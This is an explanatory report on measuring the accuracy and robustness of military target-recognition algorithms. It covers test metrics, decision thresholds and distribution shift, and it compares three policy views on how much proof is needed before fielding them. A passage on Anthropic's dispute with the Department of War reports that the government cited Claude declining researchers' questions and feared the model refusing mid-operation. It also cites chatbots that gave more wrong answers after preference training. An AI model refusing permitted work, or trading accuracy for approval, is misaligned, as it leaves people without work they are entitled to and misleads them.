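# Accuracy and robustness of military algorithms on a new battlefield

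## What accuracy and robustness mean for a military algorithm

A target-recognition algorithm is software that labels the objects in sensor data, such as a tank, truck or bus in a drone photograph. Armed forces use such algorithms to search imagery, to propose targets to commanders and, in some weapons, to choose what to strike. Most current ones are built with machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for recognising a tank from many labelled examples, instead of developers writing the rules themselves. How well the algorithm works depends heavily on those examples. A commander planning an operation therefore cannot tell directly from an algorithm's results in tests, or in the last war, whether it will be accurate in a prospective use, that is, a future operation whose place, enemy and conditions nobody has fully specified yet.

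In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carol Kuntz treats the question of how accurate and robust an algorithm will be on a new battlefield as central to command decisions. Kuntz, who spent more than thirty years in the US Department of Defense, writes that commanders need the answer to judge whether an attack will work and whether it will comply with the law of war. Three rules of that law matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military and to avoid, or at least reduce, harm to civilians.

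From here on, accuracy means how often an algorithm's outputs are correct in a stated use under stated conditions. Robustness means how well that accuracy holds when the use or conditions are similar to those tested but not the same. The use and conditions are easy to omit from the definition of accuracy, but they should stay. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct outputs "over a specific dataset", so the figure describes performance on that dataset. The department also wants its AI to be "reliable", but it promises testing and assurance only within "explicit, well-defined uses". A prospective use is not yet well defined, so that assurance largely does not cover the commander's question.

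### One classifier, from training to the field

In Kuntz's example, developers want a classifier, an algorithm that sorts images into categories, and they give it four: military tank, military truck, civilian school bus and other. The "other" category is necessary because some images will show kinds of vehicles that the developers did not think to include.

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense, divides the life of a machine-learning system into design, evaluation and deployment. In the design phase, the developers of an image classifier collect images, label each one and run a procedure to adjust the classifier's internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. The share of these images that it still gets wrong is the training error. A low training error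 shows very little about how the classifier will perform on new images, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorise the answers. It may also learn irrelevant details. If the developers photographed every tank on the same muddy range, for example, mud may become part of what the classifier treats as a tank. These problems are called overfitting, and to detect it developers usually hold back 10 to 20 percent of their images as validation data, on which they compare different versions of the classifier. The validation score is a better guide to performance than the training score, but it is still slightly too favourable because the developers pick the version that scores best.

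Evaluation comes next, ideally by a separate team with a separate test set. The team wants to know the error rate over every input the classifier could ever receive, but nobody can compute that from a fixed set of images. The test error is an estimate of that rate, and it is a fair estimate if two conditions hold.

One condition is that the test images played no part in building the classifier. Meeting it takes discipline, because each time developers adjust something in response to the test results, the test set becomes training data and the next score on it will be too high. Brown and his colleagues wrote that the defence community had in many cases not kept to such practices, and that it often assumed more capability than was warranted. The other condition is that the test images come from the same population as the images the classifier will process in the field. Developers cannot ensure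 this through discipline, because they have to guess what those future images will be like.

Even when both conditions hold, the size of the test set limits what anyone can conclude. If a classifier detects 90 of the 100 military vehicles in a test set, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 83 to 94 percent, because a different sample of 100 vehicles could have given a different result. A larger test set narrows this interval but does not correct for testing on the wrong vehicles or in the wrong landscape.

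The Department of Defense manual partly addresses that problem by calling for an independent test set, which the developers never receive and which must contain examples both like and unlike the training data. A good score on the unlike examples is some evidence of robustness, but only for the kinds of differences the testers thought of. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training from labelled examples described here, and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

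When the classifier is used in the field, an operator sees a vehicle on a screen with the words "military truck" and a score of 0.91, but there is no longer a correct label to check the result against. Field use provides evidence about accuracy only if someone later establishes what the vehicle was, which in war is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

Even a correct label may not be enough to decide whether to attack. Kuntz imagines an enemy that starts to move soldiers in school buses. The classifier may still recognise school buses perfectly, but that label no longer settles whether the vehicle is a military objective. She also considers a battlefield on which both sides drive Russian tanks, where "Russian tank" is a correct label but a very bad reason to fire. The stated use therefore has to include whether the algorithm is supposed to recognise types of vehicle or lawful targets,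 since the same output can be right for the first purpose and wrong for the second.

### What a table of counts shows

An invented example of 1,000 observed vehicles shows what the word "accurate" leaves unspecified. Of these vehicles, 100 are military targets (tanks and military trucks) and 900 are not. The base rate, the share of observed objects that are targets, is 10 percent throughout this section.

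| | Labelled as target | Labelled as non-target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not a target | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 945 vehicles, so its accuracy is 94.5 percent. That is only 4.5 percentage points better than a program that labelled every vehicle a non-target. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a model that is 99.99999 percent accurate but useless because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

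The same table gives three other figures. Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall or probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the algorithm detects. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the algorithm labels as targets, which is 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Positive predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the share of objects labelled as targets that are targets. Here it is 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent.

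The last figure is the one that matters to a person about to fire. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the algorithm found, but the person at the screen doesn't know which targets are real and has to start from the alerts. One in three of those alerts is wrong, even though the system's accuracy is 94.5 percent.

The kinds of mistakes among the 45 false alarms also matter, and a total can hide them. Suppose that 20 of the 900 non-targets are school buses and that the classifier labels 10 of them as military trucks. Those ten mistakes lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, although they put half of the school buses on the target list. Testers can make such errors more visible by calculating sensitivity for each of the four categories and averaging the results with equal weight, in which case mislabelling half the school buses lowers the score by 12.5 points. Testers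 also have to decide what counts as a mistake. A tank labelled as a truck is an error for an intelligence officer who is counting tanks, but not in the table above, which records only whether a vehicle is a target.

All of these figures depend on a decision threshold that someone has chosen. For each image, the classifier gives every label a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system reports a target when the confidence for that label is above the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same classifier might detect only 80 of the 100 targets but raise only 9 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 90 percent. With a laxer one, it might detect 98 targets but raise 135 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 42 percent. Overall accuracy would be 97.1 percent at the strict setting and 86.3 percent at the lax one. Even so, an officer searching for mobile missile launchers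 may far prefer the lax setting, because it misses 2 targets instead of 20.

Some evaluators combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 0.77 for the table. A classifier that found only 67 of the targets and raised 7 false alarms would also score about 0.77, but few commanders would be indifferent between the two. The Department of Defense guidebook makes this objection and instructs testers to ask the people who will fight which kind of error they can better tolerate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

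Kuntz wants commanders to be able to adjust the threshold, within limits. In her example, a targeting algorithm has been running at its standard setting on an isolated military base. When news arrives that pupils from a civilian school are visiting, the commander raises the confidence that the algorithm must reach before it identifies anything as a target. In the numbers above, this change reduces false alarms from 45 to 9 but adds ten missed targets.

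The adjustment is only as reliable as the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 200 vehicles with a confidence of 0.9, about 180 of the labels will be right. If only 140 are right, a commander who requires a confidence of 0.9 is getting labels that are correct 70% of the time. Testers measure calibration on test images, and it can fail when the images change.

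### Robust to what?

People in the field agree fairly well on what accuracy is and less well on what robustness is. Kuntz uses the word "robustness" to mean an algorithm's effectiveness in a future use that is similar but not identical to an earlier one. The Department of Defense guidebook defines it as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context. The guidebook's definition is far stronger, and no finite number of tests could establish that an algorithm meets it.

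Brown and colleagues define robustness in a way that is easier to work with. They distinguish it from generalization, which is good performance on new images from the same population as the training images. The 90 percent sensitivity in the example is evidence only of generalization. Robustness describes how performance changes as new data become less like the training data. They recommend plotting the error rate against the distance between the new data and the training data. The curve rises slowly for a robust classifier, but it rises sharply after a small change for a fragile one.

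On this view, a classifier is robust to a particular kind of change and to a particular degree. It may cope with rain but fail with a new camera. The graph's horizontal axis also needs a unit. When testers rotate an image, the unit is the angle. For a different enemy in a different country there is no obvious unit, and Brown and colleagues leave it to subject experts to construct one.

A more robust classifier may do slightly worse on the original test set. For example, one classifier might score 95 percent in the test and 70 percent in the next operation, while another might score 92 percent and 88 percent. A procurement officer who had only the test scores would buy the first.

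### Three kinds of decision

Whether to ask about accuracy or robustness depends on who is deciding and when. Kuntz distinguishes between decisions made in the field, in the command centre or the White House Situation Room, and in wargames.

A soldier in the field needs accuracy, which means that the algorithm identifies an enemy tank, and only an enemy tank, in the current battle. Whether it will do so is hard to judge, but the conditions are fixed. The soldier can see the weather and the terrain, knows which vehicles friendly forces are driving, and can compare all this with what the developers say the algorithm was built for. Kuntz expects soldiers to be able to recognise when the conditions in front of them do not match the design, though she does not expect them to become AI experts. She wants training exercises to include scenarios in which the algorithm's assumptions fail.

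Staff at the command centre must decide earlier and with less information whether using the algorithm in a planned operation would have the expected military effect with acceptable harm to civilians. The enemy and the civilians may move before the operation begins. The staff therefore need robustness, meaning grounds for thinking that the algorithm's accuracy in tested uses will carry over to a similar use. Another thousand test images of the same kind would only give them a more precise accuracy figure for the conditions already tested. Kuntz objects that the Pentagon does not appear to be developing tools to provide better evidence.

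Wargames pose a different difficulty because the enemy responds. Planners testing a new way of fighting have to model both what their own weapons do and how the enemy reacts. If the algorithm detects 90 percent of the enemy's tanks in the first round, the enemy will put out decoys before the second, and the false-alarm rate will rise. Accuracy is therefore one of the results of the game rather than a constant that planners can enter at the start.

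The border between the first two kinds is less clear than Kuntz's scheme suggests, because soldiers also meet conditions that nobody tested. Unlike the command centre, soldiers can see those conditions if they have time to look, but the speed that makes such algorithms attractive tends to leave them too little time.

### Three classes of use

How accurate an algorithm needs to be depends on what checks come between its errors and the use of force. At one end are algorithms that propose items for unhurried review, such as the software Kuntz mentions that scans millions of hours of video for objects that look like improvised explosive devices. Intelligence analysts examine each candidate before anyone treats it as a target. The lax threshold makes sense here. Applied to the 1,000 vehicles, it would give the analysts 233 candidates, 98 of them real targets. If the analysts throw out 130 of the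 135 false alarms, the final list is about 95 percent correct, even though the algorithm's own positive predictive value was 42 percent. This use requires high sensitivity because the analysts never see the two targets that the algorithm missed, while the false alarms take up working hours.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a person to approve. The accuracy of the approved list depends partly on how much time that person has to review it. At the threshold used in the table, the system proposes 135 vehicles, of which 45 are not targets. An officer who has time to reject 36 of the 45, and who rejects no real targets, approves a list that is 91 percent correct. With the same algorithm, an officer who has only seconds for each vehicle and catches 9 of the 45 approves a list that is 71 percent correct. The fewer errors a reviewer can realistically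 catch, the higher the algorithm's own positive predictive value must be.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The official US definition, reproduced in the Department of Defense guidebook, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. If nobody intervenes, the algorithm's positive predictive value is also the attack's, and at the table's setting one engagement in three would hit something that is not a target. People therefore have to exercise judgment earlier, when they choose the area, the hours of operation and the threshold. Before such weapons are used, the Department of Defense requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires evidence that they have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

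The accuracy an algorithm needs depends on how much harm an error does as well as on the chance that somebody stops it, so autonomy does not always call for the highest accuracy. Israel's Iron Dome autonomously launches interceptors at incoming missiles that it calculates will land in populated areas, and Kuntz cites reports that it stops about 90 percent of those fired at the areas it covers. A false alarm normally wastes an interceptor, which costs $40,000 to $60,000, whereas a weapon that targets trucks on a public road can kill the passengers of a bus if it mistakes the bus for a target.

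Kuntz calls algorithms for time-sensitive targeting or firing "sensitive", whether or not a person is in the loop. She does not apply the term to algorithms inside slow processes with several layers of expert review. The underlying idea is that a use is sensitive if an error can lead directly to an unlawful or unintended use of force, so the same software can be sensitive in some uses only. For example, the program that searches video for analysts becomes sensitive when a convoy commander runs it on live footage and has ten seconds to decide whether to fire at what it flags. The commander would need a stricter threshold than the lax one that suited the analysts.

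## Three views on how much proof is needed before use

The convoy commander with ten seconds to decide can use the program only because someone more senior already judged it accurate enough for that use. People who work on military AI disagree about how much evidence that judgment needs. Kuntz wants the Pentagon to keep algorithms out of sensitive uses until it can predict how accurate they will be. The Pentagon's current leaders want to field AI quickly and correct it in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch argue that people should keep making certain decisions to use force, however well an algorithm does in tests.

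### Predict accuracy first

Kuntz thinks the United States badly needs AI in war, because China's missiles and aircraft now threaten the carriers, ports and airfields that US forces would rely on to defend a distant ally. To show why, she imagines a Cold War in which NATO has almost no troops on West Germany's border and a large Warsaw Pact tank force stands about 100 miles away, roughly the distance from mainland China to Taiwan. Reinforcements could not get there in time. A "sensor and firing network" might stop the tanks. This software finds targets across a theatre, assigns a weapon to each and fires, either on a person's order or under rules that a person approved beforehand. If enough tanks were moving, only an autonomous setting might be fast enough.

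Such a network might have to identify hundreds or thousands of targets in one operation, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one at that scale. Kuntz therefore asks where wrong identifications would come from.

Some failures would come from the training data. Suppose analysts train an algorithm to find Russian army camps using photographs of winter exercises. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves hide the vehicles, and the troops use better camouflage than they did in the exercises. This is shift, a difference between the data that developers built and tested the algorithm on and the data it receives in use. An enemy can also cause shift deliberately. Kuntz imagines a missile that swerves to the right before impact on every flight that US sensors observe in peacetime, then to the left on the first day of the war.

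Other errors would come from the type of algorithm. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives some wrong answers at random, and nobody can predict the rate precisely. Attempts to improve it can make wrong answers more common. Kuntz cites a study of chatbots trained on people's preferences between answers. Because people disliked "I don't know", the chatbots said it less often and gave more wrong answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program works out its own strategy for reaching a goal, fails when the programmer leaves something important out of the goal. Combining algorithms can also enlarge an error. In Kuntz's example, soldiers who have searched villages full of guerrillas label training images of everyday objects and mark many of the objects as suspicious. A second algorithm relies on those labels to plan the search of a village with very few guerrillas,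 and a tired, inexperienced unit goes in expecting a danger that is not there.

The people who read the output add their own errors. In an experiment that Kuntz describes, most participants followed a robot guide into smoky hallways during a fire alarm, even though clearly marked, smoke-free exits were right beside them. This readiness to accept a machine's advice is called automation bias, and it appears to get worse under time pressure.

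Kuntz concludes that algorithms' errors may be more frequent and more harmful in war than in the civilian fields where AI has a track record, and that the Pentagon cannot say by how much. She does not conclude that algorithms are too inaccurate for war. In June 2025 she found no sign of department-wide measures that could inform decisions in the field, in command centers or in wargames. Individual programs sometimes had excellent measures, but each covered only its own system. She worked from public information and worded the claim cautiously.

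For the same reason, she would keep generative AI out of firing networks and other sensitive uses "at this stage of its development". A commander can plan around an algorithm with a known error rate of 5 percent, but one with an unknown error rate fails her test even if it is usually right. She would let intelligence analysts use generative AI if they know the risks.

For other algorithms, Kuntz proposes that the secretary of defense must authorise any sensitive use before a unit can begin it. The secretary would do this in the rules of engagement, the orders that tell US forces when they may use force. The secretary already approves specific rules for high-profile or risky operations. Senior officials would first have to ask how well the algorithm works in general, how well it is likely to work in this operation, what could go wrong and whether its use could violate the law of war. By the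 time staff draft rules for an operation, they know the enemy, the region and roughly the season, so they would have a much narrower question to answer about how the algorithm will perform. They could still answer it only if someone had already built the tools to do so.

She would hold a competition to get the tools. For two to four years, the commanders responsible for Europe, the Indo-Pacific and special operations would develop them in parallel with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the secretary would then choose the most useful set. The commanders would start with narrow uses in one region, such as helping to slow a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and extend both the algorithms and the measures to other uses as evidence accumulated.

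Kuntz opposes a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons. She thinks distinction and proportionality already require attackers to understand the effects of their weapons, and that a ban would give up the speed that makes a firing network useful. Other former officials also insist on a high standard, though they may not support her program. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, argued in a statement to the Senate that the bar for safety and reliability "must remain very high" when AI plays a role in the use of force.

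Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion about its own products. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, in which it ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave reliability as the main reason for the second exception. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that selling them for that purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such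 weapons cannot exercise the judgment that professional soldiers show every day.

Amodei left open the possibility of using the weapons later, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. His statement contains no error rates or test results. It concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, so it has little bearing on a small image classifier in a drone, and he called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital.

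The department responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had worried that the model would pick wrong targets, but the government's concern in court was that it would not follow instructions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and an objection by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington found that fear reasonable and upheld one designation by two votes to one, but it did not settle whether Claude could choose targets accurately. A California court had struck down the other designation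 in August as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which also notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

One designation therefore remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government urged the judges on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, still complaining on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management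 applications" and "weapons development". The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's February statement.

Critics of waiting can argue from Kuntz's own scenario that if only a fast network can stop the tanks, and the network has to wait two to four years for measuring tools, an enemy who attacks in the meantime will not face one. Her account of Ukraine also supports their case. When Russian jamming cut the link between Ukrainian operators and their explosive drones, the Ukrainians added an image-recognition algorithm so that a drone could identify its target and detonate without the link. Kuntz thinks this may have been the first AI sensor and firing network in war, and she reports that it often succeeded. Soldiers under fire could hardly have waited for the analysis she recommends. She also never says how accurate a system must be, so officials can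 approve one on thin evidence or keep asking for more.

### Field early and correct in use

The case for early fielding starts from competition with other armed forces. In the January strategy memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race, says that "speed wins" and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

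Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended, so Hegseth's sentence about it is not strictly about accuracy. He is more direct about testing. He wants to eliminate "blockers" in a list that runs from data sharing through "test and evaluation and certification" to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The grammar is loose, but "other" implies that testing is one of the policies that slow experimentation and fielding. A new Barrier Removal Board is to meet monthly, with power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

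Supporters of this approach also argue that a test range cannot reproduce decoys and jammers the enemy has not yet revealed, so another year of testing there may add little. Soldiers who use a system in war meet the real conditions immediately. If they report what fails and developers send a fix within days, the system improves where the war requires it. Hegseth wants to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means "putting AI capabilities in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days not years", and sending updates faster than the enemy can adapt. The Ukrainian drones are a good example, since their makers learned from the jamming what to change.

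On this view, cautious officials also tend to underestimate the harm caused by delay. Investigators may trace deaths to image-recognition software if it guides a drone into a bus, but when a soldier dies because his unit's drone lost its radio link and had no such software, nobody attributes the death to the delay for testing.

The strategy gives orders based on these ideas. One of its seven initial projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Such agents usually run on generative models, so the project may bring into the firing process the technology that Kuntz would exclude for now. The Department of War also wants suppliers to deliver their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It still plans some testing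 through another project, Ender's Foundry, which is to improve simulations and connect them more closely to development and operations.

The argument for speed is stronger if algorithms are compared with whatever a commander would use without them, because an algorithm that makes mistakes may still be better. An unguided artillery shell cannot recognise anything, and soldiers under fire misidentify people and vehicles. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded that it was climbing.

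Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He claimed that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for a more certain identification. It feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't ignore new information that conflicts with an earlier conclusion, a mistake Arkin thought people had made in the *Vincennes* case. Kuntz reports a milder claim, that precise AI-enabled weapons could reduce harm to civilians overall.

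Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks a year, its present methods hit the wrong object in 8 percent of them, and an algorithm would do so in 5 percent. For each year the army delays using the algorithm to test it further, it makes 30 wrong strikes it could have avoided. If it insists on an algorithm that never errs, it will wait forever and continue to make 80 wrong strikes a year.

The example works only because it assumes that the algorithm's error rate in this war is 5 percent. If conditions have changed and the rate is 12 percent, while the army's present methods get only slightly worse, to 9 percent, early fielding adds 30 wrong strikes a year. Comparing the algorithm with humans therefore requires an estimate of how both will perform in the new conditions, and Kuntz says nobody can make that estimate. The comparison must also account for how often the army attacks. If the algorithm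 errs in 5 percent of cases but lets the army carry out 2,000 attacks a year, it produces 100 wrong strikes, more than the 80 under the old methods, though it also hits about twice as many real targets. In addition, a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake at once, whereas different gun crews tend to make different mistakes.

Critics of the strategy itself doubt that the Pentagon cares enough about whether the systems work. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact". The memorandum does not order any measure of accuracy or robustness, though its classified annexes might.

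The 30-day rule also creates a problem for testing, because a test result applies to only one version of a model. A new version may do better on average but worse on school buses. If new versions arrive that quickly, testers must either repeat their work each time or assume that the old results still hold. Correction in the field also depends on someone finding out that the algorithm was wrong, and more attacks may take place before anyone does.

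Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) challenges the strategy on military grounds. The group accepts that autonomous attacks have many advantages and that autonomous weapons are not new, but it worries that the Pentagon is using modern machine learning in a far wider range of situations than the older, more limited systems faced. It asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, which it argues is necessary to preserve military effectiveness. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a minimum set by statute.

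### Keep some decisions with people

Kuntz and Hegseth disagree about when an algorithm is trustworthy enough to use, but both think it can become so. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch denied this of fully autonomous weapons and called for a ban on them, years before most armed forces had anything similar.

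The report first argues that a lawful attacker has to know whether a person is fighting. In many modern wars fighters wear no uniform, so the answer depends on what people are doing and why. The report gives the example of a mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns near him. A human soldier can understand her fear and the children's game, but a machine may register two armed individuals and a third person approaching fast.

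Developers could add this scene to the training data, and the algorithm might then handle it correctly. Human Rights Watch would reply that there is no end to such scenes. Whether a person or a vehicle is a lawful target can depend on a gesture, a wound, an event in the village that morning or a change in how people use a building. Nobody can list every fact that might matter, so no test set can cover them all, and a score of 99 percent does not show how the algorithm would judge the scenes that testers missed.

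Proportionality adds to the difficulty because the military advantage of an attack can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may be worth much less an hour later if the enemy column turns around. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program a machine in advance for every such situation. It also answered Arkin's point about emotions, arguing that a machine without fear or anger also lacks compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing.

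The ICRC, the Geneva-based organisation with a special role in promoting the law of war, takes a narrower position, which it set out in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons that target human beings. Its practical reason for the second prohibition is that algorithms will have difficulty telling active fighters from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its ethical reason, which no improvement in accuracy would remove, is the loss of what it calls, in a passage quoted by Kuntz, "human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity" in decisions about life and death.

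All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under four limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not civilian objects in military use, such as a school bus carrying soldiers. States would limit how long, over how wide an area and on what scale the weapons operate, so that a person can still make a judgment about a specific attack. They would also limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians. People would have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to step in and switch them off. These limits would partly replace testing, because an algorithm that never operates near civilians has fewer chances to mistake one for a target.

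Kuntz gives the most detailed reply to these proposals. She accepts that attackers must be able to predict a weapon's effects, and says the law already requires this, but she worries about the word "explain". Most modern algorithms use neural networks, whose inner workings even specialists can explain only in part, so a state could read the ICRC's wording as a ban on the most accurate algorithms. She thinks a ban on targeting people may be redundant because few algorithms could identify fighters accurately enough to satisfy existing law, but she supports a presumption against such targeting. To illustrate a problem with limits on time and area, she imagines a drone that follows a container of biological weapons until it reaches a place where the drone can destroy it without spreading the contents. A fixed boundary or deadline might force the drone to let the container go.

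Kuntz's most important objection is that a person who has seconds to approve each of several hundred targets, and who tends to trust the machine, may not be exercising much judgment. She argues that staff could exercise more meaningful control by carefully deciding, weeks earlier in a quiet office, where and when an algorithm may fire. One could add that an operator watching a distant village through a drone's camera doesn't know what happened there that morning either.

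Supporters of human control can accept much of this and draw a different conclusion. If people cannot judge so many targets so quickly, armed forces could attack fewer targets or attack more slowly. The staff officer in the quiet office also cannot know that a mother will be running towards her children three weeks later. Kuntz insists that slowing down is risky, because mobile missile launchers may move or fire before anyone approves the strike. The risk depends on the war. It would be very high in her tank invasion, and much lower for an army searching a village for a handful of guerrillas.

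### What the disagreement turns on

Some uses raise far fewer problems than the general arguments suggest. An interceptor like Iron Dome's attacks incoming missiles, which are military objects by nature, and its operators can estimate its success rate from many earlier interceptions. A drone that hunts for military trucks on a public road is a much harder case. The Pentagon could field it and learn from the results, whereas Kuntz would first want a forecast of its accuracy on that road. The ICRC's limits would rule it out if civilian traffic was present, however good the forecast.

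These answers depend partly on several factual questions. One is whether high accuracy in one place is good evidence of high accuracy in another. Kuntz expects it often will be for algorithms that combine several kinds of sensor data, such as a tank's shape, heat and metal content, but she says nobody has shown this systematically. Another is whether testers can recreate a future war's conditions well enough before it starts. If they can't, her demand for prediction may amount to a permanent ban, and the case for learning in the field becomes stronger. That case also depends on how quickly people notice and correct errors. Comparing algorithms with humans requires figures for soldiers and existing weapons in the same conditions, including how often they fire.

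Better measurements would not settle all of the legal questions. States disagree about whether a person must judge each attack at the time, or whether a commander's earlier authorisation of a system for a certain area and period is enough. The United States takes the second position in treaty negotiations, where it asks for "appropriate" human control and opposes the proposed prohibitions. It is also unclear how certain an attacker must be that an object is military, and whether an average error rate from past use can provide that certainty for a single attack. If soldiers must judge each attack at the time, an algorithm cannot lawfully replace their judgment, whether its error rate is 1 percent or 10 percent. If earlier authorisation is enough, its lawfulness depends heavily on how good the accuracy estimate available to the commander was then.

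## Why a test score does not carry over to a new battlefield

Before a war, the main evidence about an algorithm's accuracy is usually a test score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error "certifies future performance" only for data from the same distribution. This means each kind of image must appear about as often as it did in the test, with the same right answers. If the next battlefield has different trees, vehicles and cameras, a commander can't conclude anything from the score without a further assumption.

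### What an error-free test shows

Even when the data are of the same kind, a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose testers show a classifier 300 civilian vehicles and it calls none of them a target. If its true false-alarm rate were 1 percent, its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single false alarm among the 300 would raise the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

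A 1 percent limit on the error rate may still be too high. A network that examines 10,000 civilian vehicles could put nearly 100 of them on its target list, and that would still be consistent with the test result.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the classifier is equally likely to err on each one. Suppose the 300 trials are video frames of the same ten buses. A classifier that gets a bus right in one frame will probably get it right in the next, so the frames are closer to ten trials than to 300. With ten error-free trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 26 percent. Testers must also know the right answer for every vehicle, count every failure and test the version that soldiers will use.

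The assumption most likely to fail in war is that the 300 vehicles are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. If 290 of them were in open desert and ten were in a town, and the next operation is in a town, only those ten trials are relevant and the limit is again about 26 percent. Brown and colleagues warn that a test set without enough variety gives an estimate that is off in an unknown direction.

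### Four kinds of shift

A test set is a sample of pairs of x and y, where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer. On a new battlefield, the mix of photographs, the share of targets, or the right answer for a given photograph may change. An enemy may also cause any of these changes on purpose. Kuntz gives an example of each, although she groups them by the technical source of the error.

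In her example, an algorithm learns to find camps from winter photographs but has to work in spring, so its inputs change. Intelligence services are confident that the army will invade with the same units and equipment it uses in exercises. Even if they are right, the algorithm can still fail because of the leaves and camouflage.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes between core and spurious features. Core features are the parts of an input that look the same for a given label in training and in the new setting. Spurious features are associated with the label in training, but that association changes in the new setting. A tank's turret might be a core feature, if the camera can see it, while the mud of a training range might be a spurious one. If the test photographs come from the same range, the test will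 not reveal that a model relies on the mud. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), models tend to learn correlations that hold in the training data, and perhaps in the test data, but fail in settings that differ meaningfully from both.

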